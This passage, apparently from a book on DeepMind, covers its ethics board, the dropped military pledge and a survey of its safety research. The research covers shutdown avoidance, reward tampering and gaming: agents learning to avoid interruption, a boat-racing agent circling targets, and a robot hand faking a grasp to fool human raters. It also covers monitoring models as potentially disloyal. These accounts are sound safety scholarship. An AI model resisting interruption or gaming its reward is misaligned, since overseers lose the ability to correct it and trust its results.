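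Musk could have answered that the meeting gave him good reason to leave. He had clashed with Page, who considered it "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing humanity, and he may have concluded that no board would restrain a company whose head thought that way. Mallaby puts more weight on Musk's bitterness about his failed bid for DeepMind. Whatever Musk's motive, DeepMind's founders had tried to make AI safer by showing their plans to powerful outsiders, and they ended up with another competitor. Legg had warned of something like this in 2011, when he said that an arms race might begin once large organisations took the risk seriously.

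The choice of members made this more likely. People who understand a technology well enough to oversee it, and are rich enough to be independent of Google, can also afford to start a rival. A board of academics or retired judges would have been less likely to do so, though it might have found it harder to stand up to Google.

DeepMind did not publicly say that anything had gone wrong. When The Guardian asked Hassabis about the board at a press conference in January 2016, a month after OpenAI's announcement, he said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He described it as an internal board whose main purpose at that point was to educate its own members, and said that nothing major had happened that would warrant an announcement. If Mallaby is right about the SpaceX meeting, Hassabis's answer was misleading. A year later a DeepMind spokesperson told the newspaper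 that it was crucial to bring in independent experts "from outside the field of AI", but did not mention the SpaceX meeting.

DeepMind never named the board's members. Suleyman had said he wanted to disclose details, but when a reporter pressed him he refused, saying the systems people were worried about were decades away, so far off that "we can't really measure it", according to Android Authority. Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a committee for long-term questions should be set up well rather than quickly. This is a fair reason for a slow start, but it doesn't explain why the membership had to be secret. It is also unclear how the board that met at SpaceX relates to the one in Hodson's contract. The contract may have stayed in force for years while the board it provided for did no work.

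Suleyman ran a more open experiment in DeepMind's health division, which built software to warn hospital doctors when patients were deteriorating. He set up a panel of outsiders that first met in June 2016, and promised that its members would be unpaid and free to speak in public. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. According to people familiar with the event, he worried that the panel was window-dressing, and Suleyman had scoffed when he asked for the powers of a company director. DeepMind told Hodson that it did not recall this, and the panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, argued that members' freedom to speak had made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected. The panel had no power to stop Google from taking over the health division in November 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice of the announcement.

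DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for the independence that the board had not given them. In Mallaby's account, Suleyman and Hassabis led this effort rather than Legg, and by about 2017 Hassabis was at odds with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who took a shorter-term view of AI than the company's founders. DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position because it could not easily have survived alone. In 2017 it lost £282 million, having spent £200 million on staff and charged other companies in the group only £54 million for its services. The talks ended in 2021 without the separate legal structure that DeepMind had wanted.

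### The end of the military pledge

The ban on military use lasted longer than the board, but it also ended. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, in a post signed by Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika. By April, when Perrigo interviewed Hassabis, Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. In December the Pentagon gave its staff access to Google DeepMind's Gemini models through a new internal platform.

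Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on this for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he answered. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that DeepMind had to work with governments. He added that anyone, including armies, could now download open models nearly as good as the best private ones. He wanted DeepMind's more specialised work to focus on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

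The point about open models is reasonable, because withholding a technology achieves little once a close substitute is free. It works less well for the most capable systems, where the 2014 pledge mattered most. Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", since DeepMind had always weighed benefits against harms. But a promise never to do something is stricter than a promise to weigh it up, and is valuable because it holds even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms.

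The contract was weaker evidence of commitment than most contracts because Google owned both parties to it after buying DeepMind. Only DeepMind's own managers were likely to insist on the terms, and they depended on Google for money and computers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, which left DeepMind even less independent. The founders could have given an outside body the right to enforce the pledge, but no account of the deal mentions one.

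*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on a proposal Hassabis made in 2026, reports that he wants a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. The body would cover every company whose models pass certain technical benchmarks, test those models before and after release, and update its tests regularly. The commentary also describes the conditions on which Hassabis sold DeepMind and calls their outcome a cautionary tale. Unlike the board of 2014, the new body would not depend on the goodwill of the companies it was meant to restrain.

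## DeepMind's technical safety research and its debt to universal AI

DeepMind published its first widely noticed safety paper in 2016, six years after its founding. Legg told Patel that "we always had an AGI safety group", but in the same answer he dated the first hire to "2013 or so", so for about three years the group can hardly have been more than Legg himself. The recruit had already published on AGI safety, but he agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up research on making AI systems more powerful would hurt his career. Legg did not name him. Orseau fits the description, since he had written with Mark Ring in 2011 about agents that deceive their own senses, but others may too.

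### The safety group's staff

Late in 2016 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for its AI safety group. It could not establish when the group had begun and did not name a leader. Leike, a former student of Hutter's, was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard. She, Tallinn and the cosmologist Max Tegmark were among the co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In the institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she traces her interest in AI safety to the rationality community, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

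Leike and Orseau already knew each other's work. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*, Leike won a prize that year for a paper he wrote with Orseau, Hutter and Lattimore about an agent that eventually learns to act optimally in general environments. The institute and DeepMind also took turns hosting a monthly safety seminar. So the young group drew on Hutter's students, Bostrom's institute and people whom Yudkowsky had influenced.

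DeepMind's leaders did not publicize its safety research at first. *DeepMind's work in 2016* (Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, 2017) described the year's advances in Go, speech and memory, but no safety research by DeepMind itself. The closest it came was mentioning the Partnership on AI, an industry body that was to develop good practice. A year later, DeepMind wrote that it had "an established technical safety team". By then it had also opened a research unit on ethics and society, with Bostrom among its fellows.

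Eight researchers co-wrote the group's largest paper of 2017. By 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI alignment and frontier safety teams had 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted, after growing by more than a third in each of two successive years. Legg now leads an AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

### Why the first papers took six years

Legg says safety research started slowly because hardly anyone would take the job. This explains why the group was small better than it explains why there were no papers. By 2013, DeepMind had persuaded about fifty researchers to work towards AGI, even though most of their colleagues considered that goal eccentric too.

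Another explanation is that Legg had long thought safety research needs a concrete design to work on, and DeepMind had no general learning agent to study until it built the Atari agent in 2013. But the first safety papers did not need such an agent. They consist mostly of theorems about simple learning rules, some from the 1980s, and about an ideal agent that Lattimore and Hutter had defined in 2011, so somebody could have written them several years earlier.

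The field also lacked agreed problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) still called it "nascent", with no consensus on what to study, and listed several attempts between 2014 and 2016 to turn general worries into technical questions. A researcher who joined in 2016 could pick one of those questions, which made safety a less risky career. Most likely, therefore, Legg had the interest from the start but lacked colleagues who could do the work and other researchers who would read it.

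### Interrupting an agent safely

Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. Counting only these rewards, fetching is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A more capable agent might learn to disable its off switch instead.

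This example comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong. The hard part is ensuring that an agent that learns from experience doesn't learn to avoid its off switch. Newspapers missed this when they called the work Google's "big red button" for dangerous AI, since building an off switch is easy.

Orseau and Armstrong make the interruption part of the agent rather than part of its world. When somebody presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a different set of instructions, such as "stop" or "back away from the cliff". If π is the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) and π_int is the interruption policy, the probability that it takes action a after history h is

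θ · I(h) · π_int(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

I(h) is the interruption signal, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys it. The value of θ starts below 1 because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from ever trying some actions, and it rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as well as an agent that expects never to be interrupted again.

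Orseau and Armstrong use a small world to show what goes wrong. From a starting room, the agent can take a safe action that pays 0.9 and leaves it where it is, or move to a second room for a reward of 1. It can go on earning 1 per step in the second room, but an interruption there forces it back to the start with a reward of 0. With each later reward worth half the one before, γ = 0.5, the totals are

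second room, no interruptions: 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

safe action forever: 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8

If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, the plan to move to the second room is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account will never go there.

Whether a learning agent falls into this trap depends on one detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari agent, aims at the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, even if the agent then does something else. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the next action that the agent actually takes. Suppose that the agent's estimates in the second room are 2 for staying and 1 for going back, and that an interruption forces it back. For the decision to enter the room, the two rules then give the targets

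Q-learning: 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2

Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5

Sarsa's target is below 1.8, so after enough interruptions a Sarsa agent prefers the safe action. Q-learning is unaffected. To fix Sarsa, the program updates its estimate after an interruption using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this "Safe Sarsa" and ordinary Q-learning are both safely interruptible, provided that the world has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other. This is a strong assumption for a safety result because it means that no mistake is permanent.

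They then turned to universal AI to drop that assumption. AIXI itself was a poor candidate because safe interruptibility requires an agent that eventually comes close to optimal behaviour, and Orseau had proved in 2013 that AIXI does not always do so. They instead used Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience, and occasionally explores at random. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, with somewhat more exploration, this agent is also safely interruptible, at least on average over time.

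They presented this as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. The result refutes the claim that every such agent must resist, but it holds only in the limit, and θ rises slowly. In the proof, θ equals 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so with natural logarithms the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster and whether the result extends to methods that search directly for good policies, a speciality of Schmidhuber's laboratory.

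The paper's mathematics comes largely from Hutter's school, but its question comes from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and MIRI. Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was affiliated with MIRI, had suggested in 2015 compensating an agent for interruptions, and researchers at MIRI had developed the idea. In *New paper: Safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI welcomed the paper as a new approach to "corrigibility", its term for an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Legg was not a co-author.

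### True and observed reward

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) dropped that assumption. Hutter and his student Tom Everitt wrote the paper with Krakovna, Orseau and Legg, and their collaboration was the closest that DeepMind's safety research came to a Lugano reunion.

Hutter's theory has no place for a difference between the reward that AIXI receives from outside and what its makers wanted. Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two. Each state s has a true reward, which reflects the designers' intentions, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

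observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

The reward the agent observes equals the true reward in most states, but the two differ where the sensor fails, the program that computes the reward has a bug, or the agent has found a way to tamper with it. In one real case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning boat would have.

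An agent that sees only the observed reward can't learn to pursue the true one without further assumptions. For example, a household robot might observe a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen. Both readings could be right, or its sensor could read backwards, so that 1 means 0 and 0.2 means 0.8. The robot can't tell which, because its observations are the same either way. The table gives its regret per step, meaning the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true rewards.

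| What the robot does | Regret if the sensor is right | Regret if it reads backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always stands in the shower | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always works in the kitchen | 0.8 | 0 |
| Divides its time equally | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The robot can guarantee a regret of no more than 0.4, half the worst possible. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if any corruption is possible, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half that of the worst agent. The proof uses the same trick, pairing each world with a mirror image that swaps good and bad but leaves the observations unchanged.

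A natural response is to have the agent treat reward as evidence about what people want, instead of as the thing to maximise. Everitt and Hutter had proposed a version of this in 2016. The 2017 paper shows that such an agent can still do almost as badly as possible, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. This is true even if only two states are corrupt, many states offer a high true reward, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its regret can reach 0.99 per step, the same as for an agent that maximises observed reward.

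### Two partial remedies

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the shower's reward only by standing in it, where the sensor is broken. If it can ask a person in the kitchen, the broken sensor no longer matters. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can get information about each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that might be corrupt. If one state might be corrupt, three sources are enough, because at least two will be right and the agent can follow the majority.

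They used this condition to compare existing proposals. Careful human evaluations can satisfy it because the agent could receive them back in the laboratory, and learning from stories can satisfy it because people can tell stories almost anywhere about almost anything. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method from the University of California, Berkeley, in which the agent infers people's goals from their actions, is a borderline case because people's actions in one place mostly give information about nearby places.

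The other remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra information. Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed it in 2016. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random from all the states above some threshold. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the same favourable conditions, and with the best threshold, average regret is at most

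1 − (1 − √(q / n))²

where n is the number of states. If 0.1% of them are corrupt, this comes to about 0.06.

The team tested the idea on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time.

| Agent | Observed reward, four goals | True reward, four goals | True reward, one goal |
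|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | 0.378 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.049 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. With four goals, the quantilisers got nearly the same observed reward as Q-learning and about eighty times as much true reward. The results with one goal are harder to explain. Empty tiles were worth 0.1, so both thresholds select only the goal and the corrupt tile, and an even choice between them should yield about 0.45. The quantiliser with the higher threshold got far less, so the program did not behave as the simple definition implies. Everitt and colleagues point out that their general version of the method is too slow for practical use.

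Everitt and colleagues' paper draws more on universal AI than any other paper from the group. It compares idealised agents that know every hypothesis in advance, and its experiments were run in AIXIjs, software that Hutter's group wrote for universal agents. It cites page 239 of Hutter's 2005 book for the problem of an agent that takes over its own reward. The idea was therefore in print at IDSIA while Legg was a student there, three years before he wrote in his thesis about an agent giving itself the "perfect" drug. The remedies, however, came mostly from Berkeley, MIRI and other machine learning researchers.

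### Learning from human comparisons

In June 2017 researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg worked at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano and Legg's old acquaintance Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. The researchers wanted to train an agent to perform a task that people can recognise but cannot define as a reward, such as a backflip.

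The agent starts by acting at random. A person watches pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A neural network learns to give each moment of a clip a reward that would explain these choices. If it gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

For example, totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%. The program adjusts the network whenever its predictions differ from the person's choices, while the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward. To save labour, the program trains several networks and asks the person about the clips on which their predictions vary most.

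Simulated robots trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well on eight movement tasks as robots trained on the real reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The team also tested the method on the seven Atari games DeepMind had used in 2013, with about 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Breakout or Space Invaders, but it outperformed it on Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded the agent for getting close to other cars before it had learned to pass them. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

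None of this depends on universal AI. Researchers had been training agents with human approval since at least 2008, and with comparisons since the early 2010s. The method does replace the reward that AIXI takes as given with one that people can correct. These people judge the clips from outside the situation, much as decoupled feedback requires, but they can still be fooled. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

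This is the most influential safety paper Legg has co-written. In a 2018 sequel, he, Leike and others combined comparisons with demonstrations by human players, and their method beat pure imitation on seven of nine Atari games. OpenAI then applied comparisons to text, first to summaries and later to following instructions, and the technique became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It helped make ChatGPT usable and therefore popular, so research meant to make AI safer also made it more profitable. Other researchers have kept working on the original setting. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), for instance, deals with comparisons from people who disagree.

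In his 2023 interview with Patel, Legg expressed doubts about RLHF as a long-term solution. He compared it to training oneself out of a bad habit. He did not expect the result to be very robust, because a model's possible behaviour has a vast number of dimensions and feedback corrects it only where somebody happens to test it.

### Small worlds with hidden scores

Later in 2017 the safety group published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple computer worlds for testing agents. Leike was the first of its eight authors and Legg was the last, the usual place for a senior researcher. Everitt and Orseau were also authors, so half of the team had a background in universal AI.

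Each world poses one of eight safety problems, including interruption, unwanted side effects and reward gaming. The agent sees a reward, but the researchers judge it by a separate performance score that it never sees. In one world, the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, while the hidden score counts only the tomatoes that are watered. The agent can water them, or it can step onto a tile that acts like a bucket over its head and makes all of them look watered. The example relies on the same distinction between observed and true reward, but people with no interest in AIXI could use it.

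The researchers tried two leading learning methods of the time, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily. Failure was almost inevitable in the worlds where reward and score conflict, because the agents were built to maximise the reward they saw. Critics can fairly object that such a test is impossible to pass without extra information. The suite was meant to make vague problems concrete enough for people to compare solutions. It left out several problems, including interpretability, interactions between several agents, and learning the reward from people.

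The gridworlds have outlasted the methods of 2017. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, revisits them with agents built on language models.

Even in these worlds, the reward reaches the agent through a secure channel. *REALab* (2020), another paper that Legg co-wrote with Everitt and Krakovna, removed that protection. In its simulated world, the feedback is carried by blocks that the agent can push, so the agent can change its own reward by moving them. In his thesis twelve years earlier, Legg had treated an agent's ability to do this as a flaw in a definition.

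### The reward-modelling agenda

By 2018 the group had a plan for much more capable systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) aims to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". It proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it, as in the work on comparisons. Everitt was again a co-author, and Legg was again listed last.

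The plan assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The second assumption becomes doubtful for difficult tasks. A person can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but few people could judge the design of a computer chip. Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling, in which people first train simpler agents by the same method and then use them to help judge the result. For a chip, one agent might estimate its speed and another its heat output.

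This approach is vulnerable to accumulating errors. Even if each level of helpers misleads the people above it only slightly, the result might be far from what they want. The helpers may also share a blind spot. Consulting more of them would not help then, just as a majority vote fails when too many voters are corrupt. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might exploit mistakes in the learned reward and recommended continuing to collect feedback during training.

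Leike's career also moved from theory to practice. As a student he proved with Hutter that AIXI's claim to optimality depends heavily on the choice of universal machine, which is arbitrary. Three years later he was writing about user feedback and neural networks. He moved to OpenAI in 2021, where he later co-led a team for aligning superintelligent systems, and joined Anthropic in 2024. Hutter and his students continued to work on the theory of safety. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, from May 2018, covers design ideas for safe AGI in seven of its twenty-odd pages.

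### The 2025 approach

In April 2025 about thirty researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, Krakovna and Everitt, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It covers the whole problem rather than one part of it, and distinguishes four kinds of risk:

- Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm.
- Misalignment, in which the system knowingly does harm that its developers did not intend.
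- Mistakes, in which the system does harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks, which arise from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Most of the 2025 paper deals with misuse and misalignment. Legg had written in 2008 that power amplifies intention, but he did not specify whose. The paper proposes separate remedies for misuse, where the intention is the user's, and misalignment, where it is the AI's.

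The plan for preventing misuse is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. The developer tests whether a model has such abilities. If it does, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, limits access to trusted users and protects the model from theft.

There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does what people want, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. This continues the reward-modelling agenda and also draws on research in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. The second, in case training has failed, is to treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, giving it only the access it needs and monitoring what it does. Researchers also try to find out what goes on inside the model,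 to support both defences.

This plan is much easier to carry out than the proposals of 2016 and 2017 because it applies to systems that exist, but it offers weaker guarantees. Orseau and Armstrong could prove that certain agents do not learn to avoid interruption. Nobody can prove anything similar about a large language model, so the developer has to rely on tests and several imperfect barriers, all of which could fail if they share the same weakness.

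Universal AI plays no part in the main remedies. It is also no longer part of the definition of the goal, since the paper measures AGI against skilled human adults rather than by a sum over all computable environments. Legg explained this change to Patel. The universal intelligence measure depends on a reference machine, the computer used to measure program length, and different machines weight tasks differently. Nobody had found a principled way to choose one, so he came to think that human intelligence, in the kind of environment people live in, was the most natural standard.

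Legg's own thinking about alignment still retains something of AIXI. He told Patel that, instead of giving its first answer, a safe system should list its possible actions, use a good model of the world to predict what each would lead to, and then choose the most ethical. AIXI plans in much the same way, but it judges the results by reward rather than by ethical principles. Legg stressed that the proposal was his own view rather than Google DeepMind's.

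Patel objected that a system might understand ethics well and still not act on it. Legg answered that people would have to specify the principles, question the system at length about them, and keep checking its reasoning while it was in use. Legg's approach makes the safety of a very capable system depend on whether people can follow its reasoning and whether the reasoning it shows them actually drives its decisions.
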